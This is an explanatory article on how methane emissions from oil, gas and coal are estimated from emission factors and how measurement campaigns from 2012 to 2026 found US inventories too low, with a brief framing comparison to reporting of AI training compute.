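# From emission factors to measurement in methane reporting, and whether AI compute reporting could follow

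## How methane emissions are calculated from emission factors

Methane is the main component of natural gas and, tonne for tonne, a far stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Oil and gas equipment releases it through leaking valves and joints, intentional vents, and flares that don't burn all their gas. Coal mines release it from the seams they cut. For decades, companies and governments estimated these releases mostly without measuring them. They multiplied the amount of equipment, or the tonnes or cubic metres of output, by a standard emission rate. From about 2012 on, measurement campaigns kept finding more methane than these estimates, and regulators and voluntary schemes then began to ask companies for measurements. Some AI laws similarly attach duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, which a developer can either estimate or meter.

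### The formula

The standard rate is the emission factor: so many kilograms of methane per valve per year, per running hour, or per thousand cubic metres of gas. The quantity that it multiplies is the activity data. The total for a site or a country is the sum over all its sources:

$$\text{emissions} = \sum_{\text{sources}} \text{activity data} \times \text{emission factor}$$

Take a small gas-production site, with illustrative numbers:

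| Source | Activity data | Emission factor | Methane per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumatic controllers | 4 controllers | 500 kg per controller per year | 2,000 kg |
| Valves and connectors | 300 pieces | 4 kg per piece per year | 1,200 kg |
| Compressor | 8,000 running hours | 0.2 kg per hour | 1,600 kg |
| Blowdowns | 5 events | 40 kg per event | 200 kg |
| **Total** | | | **5,000 kg** |

Pneumatic controllers use the pressure of the gas itself to open and close valves, and they release some of that gas in the process. The compressor row multiplies hours of operation by the hourly emissions of that type of compressor. This follows an example in *The OGMP 2.0 reporting levels*, training slides from the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary scheme under the UN Environment Programme. A blowdown empties a pipe or vessel into the air before a repair, and an engineer can calculate the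 40 kg from the volume of the pipe and the pressure and temperature of the gas.

The calculated emissions are 5,000 kg a year, a little under 0.6 kg an hour, and nobody has to take measurements at the site. The figure stays the same if a valve sticks open and releases gas from March to October, or if the operator spends the summer tightening every joint. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acknowledged this in the April draft of its reporting rule for the industry, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010). It wrote that under such factors, a facility's leak figure stays constant until the operator changes the equipment or somebody issues new factors.

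### Three tiers, and two kinds of account

Countries compile their national totals under guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. The guidelines sort the methods into three tiers. In *Fugitive Emissions*, the 2019 guidelines' chapter on leaks, vents and flares, Tier 1 applies the formula most crudely. The compiler multiplies the throughput of each industry segment, such as all the gas that a country processes, by a default factor from the IPCC's tables, then adds up the results. Tier 2 uses the same equations with country-specific factors. Tier 3 assesses each facility and emission source individually, using equipment lists, gas analyses and records of blow-outs and ruptures.

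A country can reach Tier 3 largely by calculation, because the IPCC accepts detailed source models in place of measurements. Compilers should use the highest tier for which data exist. If the data for a higher tier are missing, they must collect them only if the segment is significant, and can otherwise use Tier 1. *Fugitive Emissions from Oil and Natural Gas*, an older IPCC background paper, explains this leniency by saying that countries with large industries were to do the rigorous work, while countries with small industries and limited resources could use the simplest method. It also acknowledges that the guidelines of the time gave too little direction on how to do that rigorous work.

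The IPCC warns that Tier 1 "may easily be in error by an order-of-magnitude or more" for oil and gas. For surface coal mines, the default factors are 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0 cubic metres of methane per tonne of coal, depending mainly on how deep the coal lies. A cubic metre of methane weighs 0.67 kg, so a mine that produces a million tonnes of coal a year would be estimated to emit 201, 804 or 1,340 tonnes of methane, depending on which factor the compiler picks. Emissions from underground mines are easier to measure because the air leaves through ventilation shafts, where instruments can be installed. The IPCC puts the uncertainty of continuous or daily measurement there at about 5%, compared with a factor of two in either direction for Tier 1.

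National inventories and facility reports use the same formula for different purposes. In the United States, EPA's Greenhouse Gas Inventory estimates the whole country's emissions by sector and year, while large facilities report their own emissions under the separate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. If an emission factor is the correct average across sites, it can give the right national total even if it is wrong for every site, because sites that emit more than the average offset those that emit less. A report on one facility has no other sites to offset the error.

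### The study of 1996

EPA took the emission factors for its inventory of the natural gas industry from one study, *Methane Emissions from the Natural Gas Industry* (Harrison, Shires and colleagues, 1996), which it funded jointly with the Gas Research Institute, the industry's research body. The study took five years and filled fifteen volumes. The researchers wanted to know whether leakage would cancel the climate benefit of switching from coal or oil to gas, so they aimed to estimate the US industry's 1992 emissions to within 0.5% of gross gas production. Their estimate was 6.04 ± 2.01 million tonnes, or 1.4% of gross production, and they concluded that the switch made sense.

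The researchers measured emissions in the field. For leaks in buried pipe, crews isolated the leaking section and measured how much gas it took to hold the pressure steady. At some above-ground facilities, they released a tracer gas, sulphur hexafluoride, at a known rate beside the equipment and sampled the air downwind. The wind dilutes both gases equally, so if the sampled air contains ten times as much methane from the site as tracer, the site is emitting methane at ten times the tracer's rate. Elsewhere, the researchers measured emissions from valves, flanges and seals and calculated an average for each type. They also found that pneumatic devices, which nobody had regarded as a major source, were the largest source in gas production.

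Scaling the measurements up to a national total was less reliable than taking them. Harrison and colleagues could collect data on only a small percentage of the sources in each category, and no one had counted how many sources there were nationally. Finding out how many separators, controllers and miles of gathering line existed took many site visits and became a major part of the project. Production sites alone had roughly 80 million valves, connectors and other fittings, which together leaked 0.33 million tonnes a year. This is about 4 kg per fitting per year, the rate in the table above.

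They acknowledged that their error bars covered only precision, writing that "Precision can be calculated but bias can only be minimized". They also said that their sampling checks had the advantage of reducing the influence of outlying data points. That is worrying for leak rates, where outliers can account for most of the gas, though it would be an advantage for many other quantities.

The factors described the industry of 1992, and people kept using them long afterwards. In a literature review, the pipeline operators' association INGAA (2015) found that the life-cycle studies of 2011 and 2012, which reached widely differing conclusions about natural gas, had introduced no new emission data and had relied on the 1996 report and a few other limited sources. In the April 2010 draft, EPA said it believed the inventory's factor for well completions was much too low. Completion is the step in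 which a crew brings a new well into production and gas comes up with the fracturing fluid. The factor dated from 1992, before the boom in unconventional drilling, and was not based on field data. Even the IPCC's 2019 factors for oil exploration take their drilling component from a 1999 publication by Radian, the contractor that carried out the 1996 study.

### How Subpart W began

The American reporting programme began with the appropriations act for fiscal year 2008, in which Congress funded a rule to make large emitters in all sectors report their greenhouse gases. The programme took effect at the end of 2009, but it left out most of the oil and gas industry's leaks and vents. EPA had included these in its first draft, in April 2009, as Subpart W. More than 80 organisations responded with over 1,200 pages of comments. Some objected to the cost, and others pointed out the absence of onshore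 production and local distribution. EPA held the subpart back and wrote a second draft in April 2010 that added both segments and cheaper methods. It published the final version, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2010), on 30 November, and companies began to collect data in 2011. EPA's *Subpart W Rulemaking Resources* lists more than a dozen later amendments, including a large revision in 2024.

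The rule required companies to report their emissions but not to cut them. It applied to facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, a unit that converts each gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A single onshore well pad emits too little to reach that threshold. EPA calculated that a threshold low enough to cover a third of onshore emissions pad by pad would require close to 170,000 reporters. So it defined an onshore "facility" as everything one operator runs in an entire geological basin. It estimated that 1,232 reporters would then cover 81% of the segment's emissions. This was a sensible way to limit the number of reporters, but it meant that one facility's figure could combine emissions from many separate sites.

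In the second draft of the rule, EPA asked companies to directly measure emissions from five of the many kinds of source, mostly parts of large compressors, for which it had concluded that no credible emission factor or engineering estimate existed. Companies would use software, engineering calculations or emission factors for most of the rest. Under the final rule, a producer calculates emissions from pneumatic devices by multiplying the number of devices of each type by a factor from a table.

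Cost was the main reason for using emission factors instead of measuring every source. The industry had hundreds of thousands of wells and over a million miles of pipeline, and the IPCC describes measurement programmes as slow and very costly. Some sources are also dangerous to approach, such as the vent stacks of dehydrators (the units that dry the gas), which EPA noted can be too hot to measure safely.

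Emission factors also have the advantages of being uniform and easy to audit. Two companies with the same equipment and running hours get the same number, and an auditor with the equipment list and the table of factors can redo the calculation without a site visit. A meter reading depends on the day, the instrument and the crew, and no auditor can repeat it a year later. Given what had happened to the first draft, requiring measurement everywhere might have left EPA with no rule.

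### When a few sites emit most of the gas

EPA already had evidence of how unevenly leaked gas is distributed among leaks. Its 2010 draft cited a 2006 study by Clearstone Engineering of gas processing plants, compressor stations and well sites. The surveyors checked about 74,000 components and found 3,650 leaks. Of these, 497 leaks, from fewer than 1% of the components, accounted for 90% of the leaked gas. Sources with very high emission rates are now known as super-emitters, and they make it hard to estimate an average from a sample.

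Suppose that of 1,000 sites, 990 emit 0.5 kg of methane an hour and 10 emit 100 kg. The ordinary sites add up to 495 kg an hour and the large emitters to 1,000 kg. The true total is 1,495 kg an hour, and the true average about 1.5 kg per site. A team with money for 30 visits picks its sites at random. The chance that it misses all ten large emitters is

$$\frac{\binom{990}{30}}{\binom{1000}{30}} \approx 0.74$$

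In that case every reading is 0.5 kg, so the team's emission factor is 0.5 kg per site and its estimate is 500 kg an hour, a third of the true total. Because the readings are identical, an error bar based on their scatter has zero width and doesn't reflect the underestimate.

About 23% of the time, the team finds exactly one large emitter. Its average then jumps to 3.8 kg and its estimated total to roughly 3,800, about two and a half times the true 1,495. No sample of 30 can give an estimate close to the true total. Averaged over many teams, the errors would cancel, but an agency usually has one study and one factor. A team with 29 readings of 0.5 and one of 100 may well attribute the high reading to a faulty instrument or an untypical day. If it drops that reading, its estimate returns to 500. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one large emitter, the team would need to visit about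 260 of the 1,000 sites.

Suppose instead that the agency learned the true average. The national total would be right, but the figures for individual sites would still be wrong. The 990 ordinary sites would each report three times what they emit, and the ten large emitters would each report 1.5 kg instead of 100 kg. Operators couldn't tell from their reports which sites to repair, and repairing one wouldn't change the figure they report.

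At processing plants, compressor stations and similar compact sites, EPA tried having companies look for leaks once a year with an infrared camera and multiply the number they found by an average rate per leak. This method rewards maintenance because fewer leaks mean lower reported emissions, but a huge leak still counts the same as a small one of the same type. For leaks at onshore production sites, EPA kept using component counts because surveys of widely scattered equipment cost more.

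### Other ways to get the wrong answer

A formula that adds up emissions by source omits any source that is not on the list. EPA's final 2010 rule left out customers' meters, as well as the gathering lines and boosting stations that carry gas from wells to processing plants. An amendment added the gathering and boosting equipment in 2015. EPA had deliberately shortened the list by ranking the more than 160 sources in its inventory and generally keeping the largest, which together made up about 80% of each segment's emissions. Because the ranking also relied on estimates, a source whose emission factor was too low could be left out. EPA did raise some estimates it distrusted, and put the leaks and vents that the new rule would cover at 272 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, compared with 131 million in the 2008 inventory.

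Equipment counts can also be wrong. The 1996 team found that national equipment figures were scarce. In 2010, EPA still gave onshore producers three years to finish counting their pneumatic devices, and let them use best available data or engineering estimates for devices they had not yet counted.

The calculations also assume that equipment works as designed. The IPCC usually assumes that a flare at a production site destroys 98% of the gas. If 100 kg of methane flows to the flare each hour, the inventory shows 2 kg of emissions, even if the flame has gone out and all 100 kg escapes. Storage tanks can fail in a similar way. EPA described how debris can hold open the valve that drains liquid into a tank at a pipeline compressor station, letting gas flow through the tank into the air. It judged the standard tank software useless for this case and asked for a camera check and, where gas kept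 escaping, a measurement. Failures like these are one way an ordinary site becomes a super-emitter.

### Bottom-up and top-down

A bottom-up inventory is a total that an analyst builds by adding up estimates for individual sources. Its entries are source-level, meaning each covers one piece of equipment or one kind of release, so an engineer or regulator can see how much methane to expect from compressors and how much from controllers. Analysts usually calculate the entries from emission factors, though they can also use measurements of single sources. With either method, the inventory's completeness depends on the list of sources.

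To make a top-down estimate, an analyst measures the concentration of methane in the air downwind of a site or over a region, using instruments on a vehicle, tower, aircraft or satellite, and then uses wind data to calculate the rate of release. An estimate that covers one whole site is called site-level, and it includes emissions from unlit flares and stuck valves even if no one listed them. The tracer releases of the 1990s applied the same idea at close range. An aircraft's reading covers minutes or hours, while an inventory covers a year, and over a region the analyst has to separate the industry's methane from that of cattle, landfills and wetlands. Top-down estimates also often can't show which piece of equipment is responsible. But errors in wind data are independent of errors in emission factors, so when the two kinds of estimate repeatedly disagree in the same direction, the disagreement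 is unlikely to be due to chance.

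## Measurements that contradicted the inventories, 2012 to 2026

Air samples from a 300-metre tower near Erie, Colorado, led to one of the first disagreements with the inventories. The tower was at the edge of the Denver-Julesburg Basin, where Weld County alone had about 14,000 working oil and gas wells in 2008. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which collected the samples, found more propane and butane in them than in those from its other tall towers. To find out why, researchers drove a car carrying instruments downwind of wells, tanks, feedlots and landfills.

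### Colorado, 2012

Pétron (2012), in *Hydrocarbon emissions characterization in the Colorado Front Range*, used the mix of gases in the air to separate the sources. Cattle and landfills give off methane but no propane. Raw natural gas contains a little propane, and the vapour from condensate tanks contains a lot (condensate is a light oil that comes up with the gas). Pétron's team took existing estimates for the tanks, then calculated how much raw gas must also be escaping to produce the measured ratio of methane to propane. The result was about 4% of the gas the county produced, with a range of 2.3% to 7.7%, or roughly twice what the inventories implied. Pétron called the emissions "most likely underestimated" and put the uncertainty at up to a factor of two. NOAA presented the work as an outside check on the bottom-up figures of companies and regulators.

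Within months, Levi (2012), an energy analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in his *Comment on "Hydrocarbon emissions characterization in the Colorado Front Range"* that the result depended on an assumption about the composition of the vented gas. The uncertainty grew greatly when he relaxed that assumption, and his estimates agreed with the existing inventories when he used other readings from the same study to avoid it. Pétron, Frost and colleagues (2012) answered in the same journal with a *Reply to comment*. Levi had found a real weakness, since a ratio of two gases gives an emission rate only if one already knows a good deal about the sources. An aircraft can measure the rate without that knowledge, and NOAA had already flown one over the basin in May 2012.

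### How an aircraft measures a whole basin

The method is called a mass balance. Wind carries clean air into one side of a basin and out the other with the basin's methane added. The amount of extra methane leaving each second is the basin's emission rate.

The crew picks an afternoon with a steady wind, when the sun has warmed the ground and stirred the lowest kilometre or two of air into a fairly uniform layer. They fly upwind of the basin first to measure the background, which is around 1,900 parts of methane per billion. Then they fly back and forth downwind, at right angles to the wind, and record how far the concentration rises above the background at each point. They also climb until the concentration drops, which gives the depth of the mixed layer. Wind instruments on the ground or on the aircraft supply the speed. The emission rate is then

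$$E = n \, u \, h \int \Delta c \; dx$$

where $u$ is the speed of the wind across the flight line, $h$ the depth of the mixed layer, $n$ the number of moles of air in a cubic metre and $\Delta c$ the excess methane at each point $x$ along the line.

For example, if the wind blows at 5 metres per second, the plume is 50 km wide and the layer is 1,500 metres deep, then 5 × 50,000 × 1,500 = 375 million cubic metres of air cross the flight line each second. At 40 moles per cubic metre, this is 15 billion moles of air. If the average methane excess is 40 parts per billion, that air contains 600 moles of extra methane. A mole of methane weighs 16 grams, so the basin emits 9.6 kg per second, or about 35 tonnes per hour.

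An error in any factor of the formula causes an equal percentage error in the result, so a wind speed that is 20% too high makes the emission rate 20% too high. The result is more sensitive to errors in the background. An error of 10 parts per billion is only half a percent of the background, but it is a quarter of the excess in this example. The wind also has to have been steady for some hours before the flight, because methane builds up over a basin in still air and the aircraft would otherwise measure that earlier methane too.

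The 35 tonnes include methane from cattle and landfills. To separate this out, the researchers can subtract an inventory estimate, which again relies on an emission factor, or they can measure ethane, which natural gas contains and cattle don't emit.

The Colorado basin had more than 24,000 active wells when Petron, Karion and colleagues measured its methane emissions in May 2012. From two days of flights, they estimated that all sources emitted 26.0 ± 6.8 tonnes an hour. Subtracting emissions from other sources left 19.3 ± 6.9 tonnes an hour from oil and gas. That was nearly three times the rate calculated from the companies' own reports to the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, and about 4% of the gas produced, the same share that Levi had disputed. Two days are a small sample, but the agreement between two different methods made it hard to attribute the high estimate to the composition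 of the vented gas.

### Two national studies in 2013

Miller, Wofsy, Michalak and colleagues (2013), in *Anthropogenic Emissions of Methane in the United States*, made a similar calculation for the whole country, using 12,694 observations from towers and aircraft in 2007 and 2008. They used a weather model to trace where the air in each sample had been, then adjusted a map of emissions until it reproduced the measured concentrations. They estimated that human activity emitted 44.5 ± 1.9 million tonnes of methane a year, about 1.5 times EPA's figure. The largest discrepancy was in Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas, where their estimate of total emissions was 2.7 times that in most inventories.

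The narrow error bar applies to total emissions, which were much harder to divide among sources because oilfields and cattle share the same plains. Miller and colleagues used the correlation between methane and propane to estimate that fossil fuel emissions in that region were 4.9 ± 2.6 times the figure in EDGAR, a global inventory that the European Commission maintains. They also concluded that livestock emitted up to twice as much methane as the inventories listed, so the oil and gas industry could not account for the whole gap.

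A few months earlier, Allen, Torres, Thomas and colleagues (2013) had published *Measurements of Methane Emissions at Natural Gas Production Sites in the United States*, with a total close to EPA's. Nine gas companies and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaigning organisation, sponsored the work. The researchers took measurements directly at the equipment, at 190 sites. They measured leaks, pneumatic controllers and pumps at 150 production sites with 489 wells, and also observed 27 completions, 9 unloadings (in which a crew clears liquid from a well) and 4 workovers.

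Scaling the measurements up to the whole country gave 957,000 tonnes of methane a year (± 200,000) for the adequately measured sources, compared with about 1.2 million in the inventory. Adding EPA's own figures for the remaining sources brought total emissions from gas production to 2.3 million tonnes, or 0.42% of the gas produced, compared with EPA's total of 2.5 million.

This near-agreement hid large errors in both directions:

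| Source | Allen, tonnes per year | EPA, tonnes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Well completions | 18,000 | 654,000 |
| Pneumatic controllers | 580,000 | 355,000 |

Completions emitted very little because most of the crews captured or burned the gas, as federal rules would soon require. If the inventory's completion figure had been right, Allen's total would have been well above EPA's. The companies had also volunteered and given the researchers access to their sites, so those sites may have been better run than the industry as a whole.

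### The sampler that could read too low

Allen's team had measured leaks and controllers with a Bacharach Hi Flow Sampler, a backpack instrument that draws in all the air around a leak. It multiplies the air flow by the share of gas in the air to calculate the leak rate. It uses one sensor for mixtures with up to about 5% gas and switches to a second for richer ones.

Howard (2015), an engineer who had helped to develop this kind of sampling, argued that the changeover could fail. His paper is titled *University of Texas Study Underestimates National Methane Emissions at Natural Gas Production Sites Due to Instrument Sensor Failure*. Suppose the sampler draws 10 cubic feet of air a minute and half of it is gas. The leak is 5 cubic feet a minute, but if the instrument stays on the first sensor and reads 5%, the crew records 0.5 cubic feet. A small leak never triggers the changeover, so the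 fault understates only large leaks.

Howard had three pieces of evidence that the failure had affected Allen's data. First, the data contained strikingly few large readings at sites where the wellhead gas was less than 91% methane, which is where the failure was most likely. Second, the sampler from the study later failed in this way during testing. Third, at some of these low-methane sites, Allen's team had also released a tracer and measured downwind, and the results were three to five times higher than the sampler's. Howard calculated that the fault might affect 41% of Allen's national total.

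Allen stood by the results. In a follow-up, his team measured 377 pneumatic controllers, mainly with flow meters in the gas supply lines, and found average emissions 17% above EPA's factor, which gives some reassurance about controllers but none about leaks. Alvarez, Lyon and colleagues examined the wider consequences in 2016 and judged them limited, because the main regional estimates of the time relied mostly on downwind measurements of whole sites. Howard's case still seems strong for the 2013 study itself, and it is a reason not to assume that a figure is right because it was measured. Companies could use the same type of sampler for some of their measurements under Subpart W, and a regulator could not have detected the fault from the reported results, since it took a second method at the same sites to reveal it.

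### The Barnett Shale

In *Methane Leaks from North American Natural Gas Systems*, Brandt, Heath, Kort and colleagues (2014) reviewed about 200 publications from two decades and found that measured US methane emissions from all sources were 1.25 to 1.75 times EPA's estimate. They thought hydraulic fracturing was unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. They also warned that the basins with the highest measured leak rates were unlikely to be typical, because national emissions would then exceed what the air measurements allowed.

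Most earlier studies had compared an aircraft measurement from one day with an inventory for a different year, and often a different area. In October 2013, about a dozen research teams organised by EDF all measured the Barnett Shale, around Fort Worth, Texas, at the same time. Karion, Sweeney, Kort and colleagues (2015), in *Aircraft-Based Estimate of Total Methane Emissions from the Barnett Shale Region*, carried out mass balances on eight days, some in March 2013. They found total methane emissions of 76 ± 13 tonnes an hour, including 60 ± 11 from oil and gas.

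Other teams drove past well pads and compressor stations and measured each one from downwind. Scaling such a survey up to a basin takes several steps:

1. Take the list of all sites from state records and group them by how much gas they produce.
2. Measure a sample from each group, ideally at random.
3. Fit a statistical distribution to the measured rates, to allow for super-emitters that the sample missed.
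4. Multiply each group's average by its number of sites, and add compressor stations, processing plants and pipelines in the same way.
5. Repeat the calculation thousands of times with resampled data to get the uncertainty.

Step 3 affects the total most. Researchers often use a lognormal distribution, whose mean is the median times $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the logarithms. If the median site emits 0.5 kg an hour and $\sigma$ is 2, the mean is 3.7 kg an hour, and 10,000 sites emit 37 tonnes an hour. With $\sigma$ at 1.8 the total drops to 25 tonnes, and with 2.2 it rises to 56. A modest change in the assumed tail can therefore create or remove a gap with the inventory, which is why the aircraft's independent total is so useful.

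In *Reconciling Divergent Estimates of Oil and Gas Methane Emissions*, Zavala-Araiza, Lyon, Alvarez and colleagues (2015) found that bottom-up and top-down estimates of fossil methane emissions in the Barnett Shale differed by 10%, well within the margins of error. Their bottom-up estimate included facilities that earlier inventories had omitted and accounted for the few facilities with very high emissions. Their top-down estimate used repeated flights and ethane readings. At any given time, 2% of the facilities produced half of the emissions, though not always the same facilities.

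Their total was 90% higher than an estimate for the region based on EPA's inventory. Karion and colleagues, however, had found that their aircraft figure agreed with EPA's national estimate for gas when they scaled that estimate by the Barnett's share of production. Even with a good measurement, the size of the gap therefore depended on the method used to scale a national inventory down to one basin. The loss was about 1.5% of the gas produced, well below Colorado's 4%.

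### From a discrepancy to a list of causes

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza, Lyon and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to the whole country in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain*. They scaled up ground measurements from several hundred production sites and other facilities, then checked the results against aircraft estimates for nine basins that produced about 30% of US gas. They estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 ± 2 million tonnes of methane in 2015, equal to 2.3% of the gas produced and about 60% above EPA's figure of roughly 8 million.

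Most of the excess came from production, where Alvarez and colleagues estimated emissions of 7.6 million tonnes and EPA 3.5 million. They thought the inventory missed emissions from abnormal conditions, such as a stuck valve or a failed separator. That was plausible, but they had measured whole sites, so they couldn't prove it or tell EPA which emission factor to change.

In *Closing the Methane Gap in US Oil and Natural Gas Production Emissions Inventories*, Rutherford, Sherwin, Ravikumar and colleagues (2021) built an inventory in EPA's format but took new emission factors from a database of about 3,200 measurements of individual components. They drew repeatedly from the full set of measured leak rates so that their estimate would properly account for rare large leaks. They estimated that production emitted 6.6 million tonnes of methane in 2015, with a range of 6.1 to 7.1 million. This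 was 1.8 times EPA's figure and fairly close to Alvarez's estimate, which used measurements taken outside facility fences.

They could then compare the two inventories line by line, and two items accounted for most of the difference. One was leaks from ordinary equipment, for which EPA still relied heavily on factors from the 1996 study. The other was unintended releases from liquid storage tanks, for example through a roof hatch that was left open or no longer seals. The standard tank software leaves such failures out.

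Until then, a company could dispute the gap by questioning the wind data, the background methane level, or the share of methane attributed to cattle. None of these objections applied to Rutherford's calculation, which used no wind data and no air samples from above a basin. A critic now had to explain why a particular factor for tanks or leaks was too high, and support the claim with measurements of tanks or leaks. EPA could also respond by replacing a factor, which a discrepancy alone did not allow. The calculation's weakness was that component surveys include few of the very largest sources, since crews often can't reach them safely or measure them with hand-held equipment. This would tend to make the estimate too low.

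### A million site measurements, and satellites

Newer aircraft carry imaging instruments that detect methane by the infrared light it absorbs, so one flight can cover hundreds of sites and show which have plumes. *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 such surveys from six regions with 52% of the country's onshore oil production and 29% of its gas production. Because the instruments miss small sources, the researchers simulated those with a model based on Rutherford's data.

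The regions lost between 0.75% and 9.63% of the gas they produced, with a weighted average of 2.95% (95% confidence interval 2.79% to 3.14%). The loss rate implied by EPA's inventory was about a third of that average. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of the well sites accounted for at least half of all well-site emissions. Measuring only well sites would have missed the 18% to 57% of regional emissions that came from pipelines and other facilities beyond the wells.

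EDF then flew its own instrument, MethaneAIR, over 12 basins on more than 30 flights between June and October 2023. MethaneAIR measures both strong plumes and the diffuse methane between them, so researchers have less to model. The basins supplied around 70% of onshore production in the lower 48 states and emitted close to 8 million tonnes of methane a year, which EDF said was over four times EPA's estimate. EDF's *Methodology for Developing MAIR Informed State-Level Estimates* explains that EDF needed other measurements to estimate emissions outside the flight areas before it could calculate state totals.

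A satellite with the same technology, MethaneSAT, worked from March 2024 until it failed in June 2025. In the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, it observed about 410 tonnes of methane an hour, according to the technology site Gizmodo, compared with 104 tonnes in EPA's inventory. For another US region, EDF used the satellite's data to estimate emissions from all sources at 142 tonnes an hour (104 to 181). The EPA map for 2020 showed about half that amount, while EDGAR's figure was 2.2 times as high.

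| Study | What it covered | Set against | Measured ÷ inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pétron (2012) | Oil and gas, Weld County | Regional inventories | about 2 |
| Miller (2013) | All human-caused methane, US | EPA | 1.5 |
| Allen (2013) | Gas production, US | EPA | 0.9 |
| Brandt (2014) | All methane, US | EPA | 1.25–1.75 |
| Zavala-Araiza (2015) | Oil and gas, Barnett Shale | EPA, adapted to the region | 1.9 |
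| Alvarez (2018) | Oil and gas supply chain, US | EPA | 1.6 |
| Rutherford (2021) | Oil and gas production, US | EPA | 1.8 |
| Sherwin (2024) | Oil and gas, six regions | EPA's national loss rate | about 3 |
| EDF (MethaneAIR) | Oil and gas, 12 basins | EPA's map for 2020 | over 4 |

The last column doesn't establish that the gap widened steadily, because EPA changed its inventory several times over these years and the later studies made different kinds of comparisons. Sherwin compared oil-rich regions with the inventory's national average, but oil basins tend to waste more gas because it is a by-product there. EDF compared measurements from flights in 2023 with a map for 2020.

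The newest national estimates also disagree with one another. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in the *Global Methane Tracker Documentation* (2026) that Sherwin's results suggest about 21 million tonnes of methane a year from US production and midstream operations (gathering, processing and long-distance transport). Another measurement-based study, by Williams and colleagues, gives 15 million. EPA's recent inventories report seven to eight million tonnes for the entire industry. Measured US emissions therefore seem to be two to three times the inventory figures, though the upper end of that range is much less certain than the lower.

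### Time of day, short campaigns and unlike basins

The best-supported objection to the aircraft studies is that they fly when emissions are highest. Vaughn, Bell, Pickering and colleagues (2018) studied the Fayetteville Shale, a dry gas region in Arkansas where operators supplied detailed logs of their work. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Temporal Variability Largely Explains Top-Down/Bottom-Up Difference in Methane Emission Estimates from a Natural Gas Production Region*. Liquid collects in old gas wells and chokes the flow, and crews clear it during the working day by opening the wells to the air. As a result, the basin's emissions varied by a factor of two over the day and peaked in mid-afternoon, when the mixed layer is deep enough for aircraft to estimate emissions by mass balance. Multiplying the afternoon rate by the 8,760 hours in a year would therefore overstate annual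 emissions.

Vaughn and colleagues were right about Fayetteville, but manual unloading made up an unusually large share of emissions there, and Alvarez and colleagues judged it too small elsewhere to distort their comparison. If the afternoon peak is twice the daily low, the daily average lies between them, so afternoon measurements overstate the average by less than a factor of two. That could explain much of a gap like Alvarez's if every basin behaved like Fayetteville, but it couldn't explain a threefold gap. Rutherford's component data don't depend on the time of a flight. Ground crews also work by day, though, so the problem still affects surveys of whole sites to some extent.

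Short campaigns are also open to doubt, because a single day's result may be far above or below the annual average. In February 2012, NOAA measured the Uinta Basin in Utah by aircraft and estimated losses of 6.2% to 11.7% of production, using data from one suitable day. This is a good reason to distrust the exact number for any one basin, but chance should produce as many results below the inventory as above it, and results for US production basins have mostly been above it.

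Repeated measurements offer a more direct answer. The Barnett flights gave consistent results in two seasons. For *Quantification of oil and gas methane emissions in the Delaware and Marcellus* (2023), Barkley, Davis and colleagues used networks of towers that ran for many months. They estimated that about 3% of the gas produced was lost in the Delaware, the western part of the Permian, and well under 1% in the north-eastern Marcellus in Pennsylvania.

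Those two basins also show that one region's loss rate can't represent the whole country. An oil producer without a pipeline connection has little reason to contain its gas, while gas is all a Marcellus company has to sell. A national estimate should therefore come from measuring many basins and weighting them by production, as Sherwin and EDF did, rather than from picking the worst. The roughly tenfold difference between the two basins is also a problem for the inventories, because a national emission factor assigns the same rate per valve in both places.

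Continuous monitors at the sites could settle the question of timing, but so far their results have raised a new dispute over how much methane comes from the largest sources. The IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026) describes a network of fixed sensors at 940 production facilities in seven US basins. At those facilities, 80% to 90% of the methane came out at rates below 100 kg an hour. In an aerial study of New Mexico's part of the Permian, by contrast, super-emitters accounted for about half of emissions, with a range of 37% to 73%. Differences between basins probably explain some of the gap, and operators who install monitors may also be more careful than others. The instruments add uncertainty too. The IEA reports that when researchers released methane at metered rates at five sites, estimates from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors differed by up to a factor of ten.

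### Where measurement and inventory agree

The gap between measurements and the inventory is smaller further along the American supply chain, and in places the measurements are lower. Zimmerle, Williams, Vaughn and colleagues (2015), in *Methane Emissions from the Natural Gas Transmission and Storage System in the United States*, estimated 1.5 million tonnes a year, compared with EPA's 2.1 million, though the uncertainties overlapped. For the pipes under city streets, Lamb, Edburg, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) found emissions 36% to 70% below the inventory in *Direct Measurements Show Decreasing Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Local Distribution Systems in the United States*. Companies had replaced old iron pipes and rebuilt metering stations since the 1990s, and EPA's old emission factors were too high because they didn't fully reflect these changes.

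In 2019, teams with vehicles and drones measured oil production sites in southern Romania, where many of the wells are old. Stavropoulou, Vinković, Kers and colleagues (2023), in *High Potential for CH4 Emission Mitigation from Oil Infrastructure in One of EU's Major Production Regions*, scaled up the results to estimate emissions of 120,000 tonnes of methane a year (range 79,000 to 180,000), about two and a half times what Romania had reported for oil production. A tenth of the sites emitted about 70% of the total. Up to three-quarters of the detected emissions came from vents that operators had opened on purpose, which better leak repair would not have reduced.

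In the same year, an aircraft flew 13 surveys around 21 Norwegian offshore oil and gas facilities. *Quantification and Assessment of Methane Emissions from Offshore Oil and Gas Facilities on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (Foulds, Allen, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compared the results with the operators' own reports. Measured emissions averaged 211 tonnes of methane a year per facility, which was 16% lower than the operators had reported, a difference within the uncertainty. The measurements were 42% higher than a global inventory for 2016. The operators knew their own equipment, while the global inventory used general rules to spread national emissions over the map.

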